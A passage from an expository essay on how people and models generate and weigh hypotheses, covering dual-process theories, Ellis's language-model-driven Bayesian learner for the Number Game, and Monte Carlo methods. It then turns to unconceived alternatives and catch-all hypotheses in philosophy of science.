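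The theory has three principles. Under the singularity principle, people consider one possibility at a time. Under the relevance principle, they consider the one that seems most relevant given the problem, their goal and what they know, which is usually the most plausible. Under the satisficing principle, they accept it unless they find good reason to reject it.

The features of the task, the person's goal and their background knowledge determine the first model. The analytic processes always do at least a little work, because the person has to turn the model into an answer. They may also examine the model itself, which is more likely if the person has time, high general ability or instructions to reason carefully. If the model passes, the person answers from it; otherwise they modify or replace it, and the cycle starts again. The cycle never requires the person to weigh two models against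 each other.

This is generate-and-test with a lenient test. Simon's house seller has to consider offers in the order they arrive, but Evans's reasoner starts with the possibility that seems most plausible. If that sense of plausibility is reliable, the reasoner loses little by stopping at the first acceptable model.

The theory also allows for a check that doesn't help. In a puzzle devised by the psychologist Peter Wason, four cards show A, D, 3 and 7, and each has a letter on one side and a number on the other. People must choose which cards to turn over to test the rule that a card with an A on one side has a 3 on the other. The right choice is A and 7, since an A on the back of the 7 would break the rule, while nothing on the back of the 3 could. *Dual-Process Theories of Higher Cognition* (Evans and Stanovich, 2013) puts the share of people who choose correctly at about 10%. Most choose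 A alone or A and 3, the cards that the rule mentions.

On Evans's account, the cards named in the rule seem relevant, and people then look for reasons to choose them. When asked, they justify their choice by the logic of the task. So people may think analytically, sometimes with real effort, and still only defend their first idea. The evaluator in Ellis's model cannot favor the first idea in this way, because it scores a concept the same whether it was proposed first or hundredth.

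### What defines the two types

Evans and Stanovich, who had each helped popularise dual-process theories, replied to critics in a joint 2013 article. Both had stopped using the terms System 1 and System 2 because "system" suggests that the brain has exactly two systems, while fast thinking includes many unrelated processes, from emotional reactions to well-practised skills. They preferred Type 1 and Type 2 processing.

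They also reduced the list of features that define the two types. Type 1 processes are autonomous. They run whenever the right stimulus appears, without controlled attention, and so make few demands on working memory, the small store that holds what a person is currently thinking about. Type 2 processes need working memory and involve what Stanovich calls cognitive decoupling, the ability to keep an imagined situation separate from one's beliefs about the real one. Without it, people could not reason from a supposition they do not believe.

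Speed, effort, awareness and rule-following are only typical features of the two types of thinking. Evans and Stanovich consider it a mistake to assume that fast thinking must be Type 1, that Type 1 thinking always causes bias, or that Type 2 thinking always gives the right answer. The 2025 review *Metareasoning* still uses their definitions.

They called their own theories, and Kahneman's, default-interventionist, meaning that Type 1 processing supplies a default answer and Type 2 processing may or may not intervene. In the rival parallel-competitive theories, such as that of the psychologist Steven Sloman, both types work on the problem from the start, and the person has to resolve any conflict between them. Ellis's model fits neither description exactly. Its evaluator starts only after the generator has finished, as in a default-interventionist theory, but it always intervenes, and there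 is no default answer.

### Matching the systems to the generator and the evaluator

Ellis called the 2023 model a dual-process model in one sentence, without saying which part belongs to which system. The natural reading is that the generator is System 1 and the re-weighing is System 2.

Kahneman and Frederick's description of proposing and monitoring supports this reading to some extent, but the number of candidates is a problem for it. Ellis needed 50 to 100 proposals to match the average ratings of eight people, and estimated from this that each person might draw a couple of dozen. Kahneman and Evans would expect each person to consider one, or a few in succession. The average ratings are compatible with either view.

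The two systems also don't divide the work as neatly as the natural reading requires. In Kahneman's third kind of case, nothing comes to mind and System 2 has to produce an answer, so slow thinking can generate candidates too. Klahr and Dunbar's participants generated hypotheses deliberately when they were asked to think of possible rules for the toy vehicle before running any experiments. Fast thinking can also score candidates, as it did in the case of Tom W.

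Piriyakulkij, Acquaviva and colleagues (2026), including Ellis and Tenenbaum, divide the work differently in *Induction and Inquiry via Probabilistic Reasoning over Language and Code*. Their model, which extends the one from 2023, keeps a small set of hypotheses. After each new example, it revises some of them with a language model and re-weighs the set. The researchers "roughly" regard this whole loop as a System 2 process.

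For System 1 they suggest amortised inference (they use the broader term metalearning), in which a neural network learns from many past problems to give a good answer in one step, without a new search. Such a network could learn to judge whether 24 belongs with 16 without forming a hypothesis such as "even numbers". They say their own model is unlikely to be a good account of fast thinking that people can't put into words, and that people probably use both methods.

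| Account | Candidates considered | How they are evaluated | When the search stops |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kahneman | Usually one | Loose monitoring by System 2, which often just accepts the answer | When the person endorses, adjusts or replaces the first answer |
| Evans (2006) | One at a time | Analytic processes, which accept a model unless there is good reason to reject it | At the first acceptable model |
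| Ellis | Up to about 100 at once in the Number Game | Prior and fit to every example, for every candidate | After a fixed number of proposals |
| Piriyakulkij and colleagues | A small set, revised after each example | The same, repeated as examples arrive | When the examples run out |

The second mapping agrees better with what Kahneman and Evans wrote. If doubt belongs to System 2, then so does holding several rival concepts in mind and giving each a probability. Weighing concepts this way also meets Evans and Stanovich's definition of Type 2 processing, at least if people do it consciously, because they have to remember the candidates and reason from suppositions they may not believe.

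The two mappings are compatible in one respect, because a slow process can be made up of fast steps. Piriyakulkij and colleagues describe the language model inside their loop as a fast, associative source of ideas, which is how the natural reading describes the generator. Kahneman's account has the same structure, since a person corrects an intuition only if the relevant rule comes to mind, which depends on the rule's accessibility.

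The effect of example order provides some evidence about how many candidate hypotheses people keep. In a version of the Number Game that Thaker, Tenenbaum and Gershman ran in 2017, players saw numbers one at a time. After 30, 31 and 33 they settled on something like "numbers around 30", and they kept to it when 24, 21, 36 and 39 followed, although these are all multiples of 3. Players who saw the same seven numbers with 31 near the end settled on multiples of 3 and ignored the 31. An exact Bayesian learner would reach the same conclusion in both cases, because the product of the likelihoods does not depend on their order.

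Evans's theory explains the first result well, since a player who already has an acceptable idea finds no good reason to drop it. It explains the second less well, because 31 is not a multiple of 3, which should be a good reason to drop the idea. To keep it, a player would have to treat 31 as a mistake or an exception. Ellis conceded that the 2023 model does not handle such order effects well in its other test, on logical concepts. But people can show order effects without considering one hypothesis at a time, since Piriyakulkij and colleagues reproduced both results with their small, gradually revised set of hypotheses.

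Some players also had to memorise three other numbers while playing, and they stuck to their early ideas more strongly. Piriyakulkij and colleagues imitated this by cutting the number of hypotheses in their model from 70 to 20. On their mapping, the second task uses up working memory, which leaves room for fewer candidates. On the natural reading, it should weaken the checking but not the fast generator. The experiment does not separate the two mappings, because a player who had the same ideas but compared them less carefully with each new number would also stay with the first one. Asking players with and without the extra task to list every rule they had considered would help to tell the mappings apart.

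## How proposing and re-weighing works as a calculation

Kahneman and Evans described proposing and checking in words, but neither worked out what probability a person should give to each of a handful of candidates. Statisticians have studied this problem because they often need an average over more possibilities than anyone can list. They estimate the average from a random sample, using techniques called Monte Carlo methods. Ellis's model and its successors are Monte Carlo methods that sample hypotheses.

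### Importance sampling

Ideally a learner would draw hypotheses from the posterior, but the posterior is what the learner is trying to find. Importance sampling gets round this by drawing from a different distribution and correcting for the difference. Here the other distribution is the generator's proposal distribution, q. The learner takes these steps:

1. Draw a number of hypotheses from q.
2. Give each draw a weight of P(h) × P(X | h) ÷ q(h), which is its prior times its likelihood, divided by the probability of drawing it.
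3. Add up the weights and divide each one by the total, so that they sum to 1.

The generator proposes hypothesis h with probability q(h), and each draw of h gets the weight P(h) × P(X | h) ÷ q(h). Dividing by q(h) corrects for how often the generator proposes h, just as pollsters who have interviewed too many pensioners count each one for less. On average, h therefore contributes q(h) times its weight per draw, which is P(h) × P(X | h) for any q(h) above zero. This is the numerator of Bayes' rule. The average weight of all the draws estimates the denominator, the sum over every hypothesis that makes the exact calculation so long.

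Suppose a learner in the Number Game has seen the single example 16, and "even numbers" comes to mind with probability 0.70, "all numbers" with 0.25 and "powers of two" with 0.05. In twenty draws, the learner might get "even numbers" 14 times, "all numbers" 5 times and "powers of two" once.

| Hypothesis | q | Draws | Prior × likelihood | Weight of each draw | Total weight | Share of total | Share if the learner does not divide by q |
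|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Even numbers | 0.70 | 14 | 0.0100 | 0.0143 | 0.200 | 33% | 79% |
| All numbers | 0.25 | 5 | 0.0040 | 0.0160 | 0.080 | 13% | 11% |
| Powers of two | 0.05 | 1 | 0.0167 | 0.3333 | 0.333 | 54% | 9% |

The shares of 33%, 13% and 54% are the exact posterior. Dividing the total weight of 0.613 by 20 gives 0.0307, the exact sum in the denominator of Bayes' rule.

The match is perfect because the draws fell exactly in proportion to q, which usually won't happen. "Powers of two" turns up exactly once in about 38% of samples of twenty. In 36% it never turns up, so its share is zero. In 19% it turns up twice, and its share rises to about 72%. A person has only one sample, so these errors don't average out as they would over many.

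Importance sampling also needs q to be above zero for every hypothesis with nonzero posterior probability, because weighting can't add a hypothesis that the generator never produces.

### Using the data twice

If the learner weights each draw by prior times likelihood but forgets to divide by q, "powers of two" falls from 54% to about 9%, and "even numbers" rises to 79% (last column of the table).

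Leaving out the division by q counts the data twice. A generator given the example 16 tends to propose rules that fit it, so 16 has already influenced which hypotheses come up and how often. The evaluator then uses 16 again as evidence. Dividing by q removes the generator's influence, so 16 counts only once, as evidence.

A better generator does not solve the problem. Suppose q equaled the posterior, so that "powers of two" came up in 54% of draws. The correct weights would all be equal, and the learner could estimate the posterior by counting draws. A learner who still multiplied by prior and likelihood would count both twice and give "powers of two" about 71% instead of 54%.

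One way to avoid double counting is to have the generator draw hypotheses from the prior, without using the data. The prior then cancels, and each draw's weight is its likelihood. This is correct but usually works badly when the space of hypotheses is large. Ellis tested a version of the 2023 model that proposed number concepts without using the examples, and for this reason it matched people's ratings poorly.

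### Ellis's shortcut

Ellis wrote down the importance sampling formula but did not use it. The formula divides by q, the probability that the language model produces a given sentence, and the strongest models available, such as GPT-4, did not provide that probability. The 2023 model instead removes duplicate proposals and weights each remaining concept by its prior times its likelihood.

The shortcut avoids the mistake in the last column of the table because it counts each distinct hypothesis once. After the twenty draws, the learner has a list of three hypotheses, and "even numbers" appears on it once even though it was drawn fourteen times. Weighting the three by 0.0100, 0.0040 and 0.0167 applies Bayes' rule to that set, so it gives the exact posterior over the set. The same is true of any set the generator proposes.

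In a space this small, the shortcut is more reliable than proper importance sampling. A sample of twenty contains all three hypotheses about 64% of the time, and the shortcut is then exactly right, however often each one came up. The importance sampling estimate still depends on the counts. It is 54% if "powers of two" came up once, 72% if it came up twice, and higher if it came up three times.

Double counting can return when there are many hypotheses. Suppose 100 arithmetical rules and 100 rules about digits are all equally probable given the data, and the generator is nine times as likely to propose an arithmetical rule as a digit rule. Twenty draws will give about 18 arithmetical rules and two digit rules, with few repeats to remove. The shortcut then gives the arithmetical rules about 90% of the belief, when the correct share is 50%. Importance sampling corrects this by giving each digit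 rule nine times the weight of each arithmetical rule. The shortcut would also reach 50%, but only after enough draws to collect nearly all 200 rules.

Ellis's model of number concepts, with 50 to 100 proposals, presumably lies between these cases. Its hypotheses are sentences, so a rule that the language model words in several ways counts as several hypotheses and gets several shares. Ellis also used the same shortcut when fitting the model to human answers, adjusting the prior and a setting that sharpens or flattens the posterior. The fitted values may therefore make up for some of the distortion, which would make the fitted prior a less reliable record of what people find plausible.

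The later model by Piriyakulkij and colleagues avoids the missing number differently, by treating q as uniform over the current hypotheses and the new ones the language model just generated. Dividing every weight by the same number doesn't change their relative sizes, so q drops out. As with Ellis's shortcut, the calculation covers only the proposed hypotheses.

### Effective sample size

Twenty draws with very unequal weights are worth less than twenty equal ones. Statisticians measure the loss by the effective sample size, the number of draws from the posterior itself that would give an equally precise answer. They usually estimate it as:

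effective sample size ≈ 1 ÷ (sum of the squared normalised weights)

In the example, the single draw of "powers of two" has 54% of the weight, and the other nineteen draws have between 2% and 3% each. The squared weights add up to 0.306, so the twenty draws are equivalent to about 1/0.306 ≈ 3.3 equally weighted draws.

Elvira, Martino and Robert (2018), in *Rethinking the Effective Sample Size*, traced how statisticians derived this formula and found it a poor approximation. The formula always gives a value between 1 and the number of draws, even when the true value is close to zero. It uses only the weights, so it ignores which hypotheses they belong to and what question the learner is trying to answer. If the learner wants to know whether 64 belongs to the concept, one draw is enough, because 64 belongs under all three hypotheses. The same sample is much less useful for judging 24, which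 belongs only if "powers of two" is wrong.

The formula is most misleading when the generator has missed a probable hypothesis. Suppose twenty draws contain 15 of "even numbers", 5 of "all numbers" and none of "powers of two", the most probable hypothesis. The weights are then nearly equal, so the formula gives 19.9 out of a possible 20.

Chatterjee and Diaconis (2015), in *The sample size required in importance sampling*, proposed trusting a sample size only when the largest weight's share of the total, averaged over many samples of that size, is small, say below 1%. For samples of twenty in the example, the average is about 31%, far above that threshold. But they also constructed a case in which the test fails. Suppose one of a million hypotheses has half the posterior probability, the others share the rest equally, and the generator proposes all of them with equal probability. A learner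 who draws 1,000 will miss the important one about 99.9% of the time, and all 1,000 weights will then be equal, each with 0.1% of the total. Even including the rare samples that contain the important hypothesis, the largest share averages only about 0.2%. The sample size therefore passes the test, because a learner can't detect a missing hypothesis from the weights of the others.

### How many proposals are enough

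If each draw has probability q of proposing a hypothesis, the chance that n draws all miss it is (1 − q) to the power n. With q = 0.05, ten draws miss "powers of two" 60% of the time, and fifty draws miss it 8% of the time. The learner needs 90 draws to bring the risk below 1%. If the generator proposed the right hypothesis only once in 10,000 tries, the learner would need about 46,000 draws to reach the same 1% risk.

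Chatterjee and Diaconis proved a more general result. It depends on the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far the proposal distribution is from the posterior:

D = sum over all hypotheses of posterior(h) × log(posterior(h) ÷ q(h))

D is zero when the generator proposes hypotheses exactly in proportion to their posterior probabilities, and grows as the generator under-proposes hypotheses that the posterior favours. Chatterjee and Diaconis showed that, under fairly general conditions, roughly e^D draws are necessary and sufficient.

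The number of draws needed grows exponentially with D, which makes large problems hard. Suppose a hypothesis consists of 100 yes-or-no parts. The posterior gives "yes" a probability of 0.7 on each part, but the generator chooses "yes" or "no" with equal probability. D is then 8.2, and the learner needs about 3,700 draws. With 200 parts, D doubles and the number of draws rises to about 14 million. The calculation is the same as in one of their coin-toss examples. The usual method, which sets the sample size from the variance of the estimate, would require 2.8 million draws for the 100 parts, far more than the theorem does.

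Chatterjee and Diaconis showed that when the weights are normalised, as in step 3, a learner whose sample is far too small will very probably put all their belief on a set of hypotheses that may deserve almost none. The learner who has drawn only "even numbers" and "all numbers" is in this position on a small scale.

For the three hypotheses, D is 0.96 and the rule gives fewer than three draws, which is too few. The rule assumes that the ratio of posterior to q is about the same for most hypotheses with high posterior probability, but in the example it is about 11 for "powers of two" and about a half for the other two. Beh, Flayac and colleagues (2026), in *Consistency considerations for rare-event importance sampling*, found a condition that covers such cases. They studied the estimation of small probabilities, but the argument also applies to hypotheses. The number of draws has to be large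 compared with the ratio for nearly every hypothesis likely to be drawn from the posterior. A ratio of 11 therefore requires several times 11 draws, which agrees with the finding that 10 are too few and 50 are usually enough.

### Why one sample can still be enough

These numbers seem to conflict with a well-known argument that people should decide on the basis of one or two samples. Vul, Goodman and colleagues (2014), in *One and Done?*, considered someone choosing between two options, one of which is right with probability p according to the posterior. The best policy is always to pick the more probable option, which succeeds p of the time. A person who instead draws a few samples from the posterior and follows the majority succeeds with probability:

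m × p + (1 − m) × (1 − p)

Here m is the chance that most of the samples favour the more probable option. With a 70/30 posterior and one sample, m is 0.7 and the person is right 58% of the time. With three samples, m rises to 0.784 and accuracy to 61%. A coin toss is right 50% of the time, and the best possible accuracy is 70%. One sample therefore improves on a coin toss by 8 of a possible 20 percentage points, and two more samples add only about 3.

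Vul and colleagues then accounted for the time that sampling takes. Suppose acting on a decision takes ten seconds, drawing a sample takes one second, and each right answer earns a point. In an hour, a person who guesses at random makes 360 decisions and gets about 180 right. A person who draws one sample per decision makes 327 and gets about 190 right, and a person who draws three makes 277 and gets about 170 right, so one sample is best. If each wrong answer also lost a point, about five samples would be best in this example. Averaging over all values of p, Vul and colleagues found that one sample is best for a wide range of acting and sampling times.

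Making a good choice takes far fewer samples than estimating a probability accurately. The mathematician Jacob Bernoulli thought that reaching "moral certainty" about the odds of an event with two possible outcomes would take more than 25,000 observations.

But the samples in this argument come from the posterior, whereas a generator's draws come from q. The generator in the example proposes "even numbers" 70% of the time and "powers of two" 5% of the time, which is almost the reverse of what the data support. To approximate one posterior sample, a learner can draw many hypotheses from q, weight them and pick one at random in proportion to the weights. That single sample might take fifty proposals. Vul and colleagues assume that people can draw from the posterior by some algorithm, so their result gives the number of samples worth drawing but not the computation each one requires.

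### Markov chain Monte Carlo

In importance sampling, evaluation comes too late to affect which hypotheses the generator puts forward. Markov chain Monte Carlo, or MCMC, alternates the two. The learner holds one hypothesis at a time and moves from it to others, in such a way that the time spent on each hypothesis matches its posterior probability in the long run. The best-known version, the Metropolis–Hastings algorithm, works like this when the learner is as likely to propose a move in one direction as in the other:

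1. Start with any hypothesis.
2. Propose a different one.
3. Compare their values of prior times likelihood. If the new one is higher, move to it. If it is lower, move with a probability equal to the new value divided by the old one.
4. Otherwise stay, and count the current hypothesis again.
5. Go back to step 2.

The learner never has to compute the sum in Bayes' rule, because step 3 uses only a ratio. Suppose the learner has seen 16, starts with "even numbers" and proposes each of the other two hypotheses with equal probability. The learner always accepts a move to "powers of two", since 0.0167 is more than 0.0100. The learner accepts a move back 60% of the time, and a move from "even numbers" to "all numbers" 40% of the time. After one step, the learner has a 50% chance of holding "powers of two". After two steps the chance is 54%, and the chances for the other two hypotheses are within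 about two percentage points of their posterior probabilities.

Dasgupta and colleagues used this algorithm to model how people think of hypotheses, with the number of visits to a hypothesis representing its judged probability. In their model, evaluation affects generation in two ways. First, new proposals are mostly close to the current hypothesis, so the accepted hypothesis determines where the search goes next. Second, a learner with a good hypothesis rejects most proposals and so adds few new hypotheses to its list, while a learner with a bad one keeps moving to new ones.

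However, early samples depend on the starting point. Statisticians often discard these samples, which they call the burn-in, but a person who stops early cannot. Dasgupta and colleagues used this dependence to explain some biases in human judgement. The problem looks smaller than it is with three hypotheses, because the learner can get from any one to any other in a single step. Suppose the examples are 16, 8, 2 and 64, and the learner can get from "even numbers" to "powers of two" only through "multiples of four". That rule does not include 2, so its likelihood is zero and the learner rejects it every time. The learner therefore never leaves "even numbers", although "powers of two" has a prior times likelihood about 960 times as high.

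When the generator favours some moves over others, the rule in step 3 has to correct for this by again dividing each hypothesis's prior times likelihood by q before taking the ratio. The generator from the earlier example draws from q whatever the current hypothesis is, and it proposes "powers of two" only once in twenty steps on average. Once there, the learner accepts a proposed return to "even numbers" only about 4% of the time and stays for about 24 steps. MCMC does not fix a poor generator, but it can use a generator that proposes sensible changes to the current idea.

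Without such a generator, the search can be very long. For the logical concepts in Ellis's second test, the rival model made about a billion Metropolis–Hastings proposals in total to search a formal language, and ended up with about 45,000 distinct concepts to weigh. Ellis's model drew 100 proposals for each new batch of examples.

### Sequential Monte Carlo

People usually see examples one after another, and it would be wasteful to begin a new search each time. Sequential Monte Carlo methods, also called particle methods or particle filters, keep a small set of hypotheses and update it as data arrive. Each hypothesis in the set is a particle. When a new example comes in, the learner does the following:

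1. Change some or all of the particles, to give the set a chance of including new ideas.
2. Re-weigh each particle by how well it explains the data.
3. Resample, drawing a new set from the old one in proportion to the weights.

Without step 3, a few particles would come to hold nearly all the weight, a problem called degeneracy. *A forward-only scheme for online learning of proposal distributions in particle filters* (2026) describes the solution as discarding low-weight particles and copying high-weight ones.

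Resampling has its own problem, because it can eliminate hypotheses that the learner will need later. Suppose a learner has seen 16 and holds ten particles, of which five are "powers of two", three are "even numbers" and two are "all numbers". The next example is 8. The learner multiplies each weight by the likelihood of 8, which is 1/6, 1/50 or 1/100. "Powers of two" now has 91% of the weight, close to the exact 92%. If the learner then draws ten new particles in these proportions, there is a 40% chance that all ten will be "powers of two". The formula for effective sample size will still give ten, the maximum, because the weights are equal again, as Elvira and colleagues point out. If all ten are "powers of two" and the next example is 10, no particle fits, although five of the original ten would have.

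Allowing for some error in the data softens this. Under Ellis's likelihood, a small share of examples come at random from the whole range 1 to 100. If that share is 10%, then after 16, 8 and 10 an exact learner gives "even numbers" a probability of 56% and still gives "powers of two" 37%, because 16 and 8 were strong evidence for it. But if every particle holds the same rule, re-weighing has no alternatives to compare, so the learner needs new hypotheses from step 1.

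Piriyakulkij, Langenfeld and colleagues used a language model for that step in *Doing Experiments and Revising Rules with Natural Language and Probabilistic Reasoning* (2024). After each observation, their program keeps the particles that explain the data best and has the language model revise the worst ones, using the old hypotheses and the latest results. Evaluation therefore also guides which new hypotheses the language model proposes.

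This raises the worry about double use again, since the generator now sees all the data and all the earlier hypotheses. The 2024 paper proves that the method is still correct on average, however much the generator uses the data, provided that each new weight is divided by the probability of proposing that hypothesis. In practice, language models do not supply this probability. The later version uses a uniform q, which gives hypotheses outside the proposed set zero probability, so the guarantee then covers only that set.

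Some evidence suggests that the feedback helps. In one test the program played a version of Zendo, a game in which players work out a hidden rule about arrangements of coloured blocks. The sequential method got an average of 6.55 of 8 test arrangements right. A method that drew all its hypotheses in one batch got 6.01, and a batch method that then refined its hypotheses got 6.18. In a second test, about which objects set off a machine, the sequential method completely solved 35% of the problems, and the batch methods solved 10% and 15%. The second test had only 20 problems, so that gap is less certain than it looks.

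The sequence of distributions can also be artificial. Le Fay, Chopin and Vihola (2026) note in *On the complexity of standard and waste-free SMC samplers* that statisticians often construct one that leads from an easily sampled distribution to the one they want. A learner with all the examples at once could first treat them as weak evidence and then gradually count them more heavily, so that the particles spread out before they settle.

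A learner can also build up an answer in stages and evaluate the unfinished versions. Suppose an answer has twenty steps, with two options at each, and only one sequence is right. A learner who generates whole answers at random succeeds about once in a million tries. One who can recognise a wrong step immediately needs about two tries per step, or forty in all.

Zhu and Lu (2026), in *On the Power of (Approximate) Reward Models for Inference-Time Scaling*, studied language models that reason step by step. They proved that without any score for partial answers, the computation needed to sample good answers grows exponentially with the number of steps in the worst case. With a good enough score, sequential Monte Carlo needs computation that grows roughly with the square of the number of steps.

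The score can be imperfect, but the error allowed at each step shrinks in proportion to 1 divided by the number of steps in the answer. The ideal score for a partial answer is the average quality of everything that could follow from it, which is usually impossible to compute. So only a learner who can tell early on that an idea is promising gets the saving. Kepler could test a finished orbit against his observations, but a partly developed theory of an orbit is harder to score.

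### The objection that approximating is also intractable

Kwisthout, Wareham and van Rooij (2011) argued in *Bayesian Intractability is not an Ailment that Approximation Can Cure* that Bayesian inference is too hard for the mind even to approximate. They were replying to a common defense among cognitive scientists, who often say that the mind approximates Bayesian inference when critics object that it is too hard.

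Their example is the search for the most probable explanation. The learner has some observations, a set of statements that may each be true or false, and a network that records how the statements and observations depend on one another. The learner must find the combination of true and false values for the statements that is most probable given the observations. Twenty statements have about a million combinations, and thirty have about a billion.

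Computer scientists have proved that finding the combination with the highest probability is NP-hard. This means it is at least as hard as every problem whose solutions are quick to check, and researchers generally expect any method that solves every case to take impossibly long on some large ones. It is also NP-hard to find a combination whose probability is close to the highest, or one whose probability is above a fixed level, whatever level between 0 and 1 one chooses. The last task is a form of satisficing, so lowering the aspiration level does not remove the difficulty. Kwisthout (2016), in *The Parameterized Complexity of Approximate Inference in Bayesian Networks*, adds that approximation by sampling is also intractable in general.

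Kwisthout and colleagues accept that minds probably use quick and inexact methods, and that sampling programs often run fast and do well. They attribute this success to the choice of problems, since a method can be fast and accurate on some inputs and fail on the rest. The theory as stated, however, covers all inputs. They propose specifying which inputs the theory is for and then proving that the calculation is tractable for those inputs. If the network of dependencies is simple enough, for example close to a branching tree with few loops, even the exact calculation is tractable.

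Vul and colleagues responded to the objection that small samples are too crude to count as Bayesian. They argued that people can act on very few samples and still do nearly as well as possible over a long run of decisions. This doesn't address Kwisthout and colleagues' objection, because it assumes that the person can sample from the posterior, which can take impossibly long.

A better reply is that the two-stage procedure always takes little computation. Twenty proposals checked against four examples take 80 checks, however many hypotheses there are. The intractability results are compatible with a learner doing this, but they imply that no procedure with so little computation can come close to the right answer in every case. An advocate of the two-stage account can accept that and claim only that people do well on the problems they usually meet.

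A good generator makes this possible. The theorem of Chatterjee and Diaconis supports the same conclusion as the NP-hardness results, but it is more useful because it relates the number of draws needed to how well the generator matches the problem. If the divergence between them is small, a few dozen draws are enough even in an infinite space. Most of the work of finding good hypotheses has then already been done in building the generator, through evolution, years of experience or the training of a language model. No generator can match every possible problem, so one that learned from familiar problems may need impractically many draws on an unfamiliar one.

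This defends the account as a theory of how people reason, but it weakens the claim that people are approximately Bayesian. Levy (2023), in *Can Bayesian models of cognition show that we are epistemically rational*, rejects the idea that the mind is rational because it approximates Bayesian reasoning, calling it a mistake on any reasonable understanding of approximation. Levy is more open to the weaker view that the brain is rational given its limited resources, at least as a method for research. The calculations above support a similar distinction. A learner with twenty proposals computes an exact posterior over those proposals, but how close this is to the full posterior depends on a divergence that the learner cannot measure.

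## Hypotheses that are never proposed

A posterior over only the proposed hypotheses can strongly favor one that the full posterior nearly rules out. A player of the Number Game who sees 16, 8, 2 and 64 but thinks only of "even numbers" and "all numbers" will be 95% sure of "even numbers", but its probability in the full posterior is about 0.1%. The player will also be certain that 10 belongs to the concept, because both hypotheses contain it, when the probability that it belongs is about 0.1%.

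The error comes from dividing each weight by the total for the proposed set. The weights of the two candidates are tiny (0.00000008 and 0.000000004), but after the division they add up to 100%, as larger weights would. Each further example that is a power of two doubles the odds of "even numbers" against "all numbers", so after ten examples the player is 99.9% sure of "even numbers".

Kepler's search for the shape of planetary orbits is a real example. Dasgupta and colleagues quote him as working "under the spell of common opinion" and add that he had fitted an oval to his observations and rejected it. He then worked for another seven years before trying an ellipse and realising it was mathematically equivalent to the oval. Kepler wrote that the truth he had chased away came back in disguise. If so, he failed to propose the right curve and also rejected it under another description, which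 an ideal evaluator would not do.

### Stanford's unconceived alternatives

The philosopher Kyle Stanford thinks that scientists are usually in a similar position. In a 2006 book he argued that their best theories have serious rivals that nobody has thought of yet, which he calls unconceived alternatives. Magnus (2009), in *Inductions, red herrings, and the best explanation for the mixed record of science*, reconstructs the argument roughly as follows:

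1. Scientists often accept a theory because they have ruled out its known rivals.
2. This method is reliable only if the known rivals include every serious possibility.
3. Past scientists typically failed to think of serious alternatives to their favoured theories.
4. Present scientists are therefore probably failing in the same way.
5. So nobody should believe a present theory insofar as it rests on ruling out rivals.

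The evidence for the third step is historical. Stanford traces mechanics from Aristotle through Descartes and Newton to the present in his Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, *Underdetermination of Scientific Theory*. He claims that the evidence available at each stage also strongly supported the later theories, which nobody had yet conceived.

Magnus accepts that the argument reveals something important, but not that it undermines all of science. Ruling out rivals is safe when the list of candidates is complete. If one of five people in a secluded manor committed a murder and the evidence clears four, the fifth is guilty. The argument also works only if the missing theory was as well supported at the time as the accepted one. In 1785, every observation involved objects too slow to show the effects of special relativity. Physicists could not have ruled the theory out, but by the standards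 of the day they could reasonably have dismissed it as a fantasy.

In Bayesian terms, relativity in 1785 had about the same likelihood as Newton's mechanics and a much lower prior, so leaving it out made little difference to what physicists should have believed. Leaving out "powers of two" after four examples makes a large difference, because the examples already favour it overwhelmingly. Stanford's argument is strongest for historical cases in which scientists failed to consider a hypothesis that their evidence already favoured in this way.

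The philosopher Philip Kitcher responds to worries about unknown rival hypotheses by asking critics to produce one. In the Number Game, a player who followed this policy would remain 95% confident in "even numbers" until somebody mentioned powers of two. The policy makes sense only if the learner has reason to think that such omissions are rare.

### Reserving probability for "something else"

One remedy is to add "something else" to the list of hypotheses, so that the list is always complete. The philosopher Abner Shimony named this the catch-all hypothesis. The statistician Leonard Savage proposed adding it in a debate with fellow statistician George Barnard, published in 1962 and reprinted in the blog post *The "catch-all" factor* (2015). Barnard replied that a hypothesis is useful only if one can calculate the probability of the data from it, and asked for the probability that a penny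 lands heads given "something else". Savage agreed that such probabilities are vague, but thought the remedy would work for anyone who could honestly call "something else" improbable.

The Number Game shows how much depends on the missing likelihood. Suppose the player gives "even numbers" a prior of 0.5, "all numbers" 0.4 and "something else" 0.1. The result after 16, 8, 2 and 64 depends on what "something else" means:

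| Meaning of "something else" | Likelihood of the four examples | Posterior of "something else" | Posterior of "even numbers" |
|---|---|---|---|
| A concept that does not contain 16 | 0 | 0% | 95% |
| Any set of numbers from 1 to 100, all equally probable | about 0.000000009 | 1% | 94% |
| Powers of two | 0.00077 | 99.9% | 0.1% |
| Exactly 2, 8, 16 and 64 | 0.0039 | 99.98% | 0.02% |

A player with no idea what is missing would naturally choose the second row, but it hardly changes anything. Most sets of numbers are large and follow no pattern, so on average they explain the examples about as badly as "all numbers" does. Reserving 10% for the unknown therefore does not protect this player from overconfidence.

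Wesley Salmon (1990), in *The Appraisal of Theories*, called the catch-all's likelihood "utterly intractable". In science the catch-all contains every theory that no one has yet conceived, so knowing its likelihood would require predicting the future history of science.

Steele and Stefánsson, in *Belief Revision for Growing Awareness*, also doubt that a person can always make sense of "none of the above", because doing so seems to require some grasp of the full range of possibilities. This objection is weaker in the Number Game, where a player can at least define the full range of concepts as all the sets of numbers from 1 to 100. But the second row of the table shows that defining the range is not enough.

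### Open-minded Bayesianism

Bayes' rule has no step for adding a hypothesis. A learner who has never thought of "powers of two" in effect gives it a prior of zero, and zero times any likelihood is zero, so no amount of data can raise its probability. Philosophers call this the problem of new theories, which John Earman discussed in a 1992 book on Bayesian reasoning.

In the 1962 debate, the statistician Dennis Lindley suggested adding a new hypothesis when somebody thinks of it. Bartlett objected that its prior would then be zero one day and above zero the next. Lindley answered that he had kept a small probability for other hypotheses all along. Barnard pointed out that this probability might be anything up to 1.

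Wenmackers and Romeijn (2016), in *New Theory about Old Evidence*, turned this kind of answer into a procedure, which they call open-minded Bayesianism. The catch-all always has a prior above zero, but the learner never puts a number on it. Most of the time the learner does not mention the catch-all and states only conditional probabilities, which hold if the right hypothesis is on the current list. When a new hypothesis arrives, the learner does the following:

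1. Give the new hypothesis a prior in hindsight, taking it out of the catch-all.
2. Scale down the priors of the other listed hypotheses by a common factor.
3. Recalculate the posteriors using all the data so far.

Their example is a food inspector who tests five dishes from a restaurant kitchen. She assumes that a clean kitchen infects 1% of its dishes and a careless one 20%. All five tests are positive, so if the two hypotheses had equal priors, a careless kitchen is now more than three million times as probable as a clean one. But even a careless kitchen would produce this result only about once in 3,000 times, so she wonders whether her test strips are contaminated. Contaminated strips would always give five positives, so with equal priors, contamination is 3,125 times as probable as a careless kitchen.

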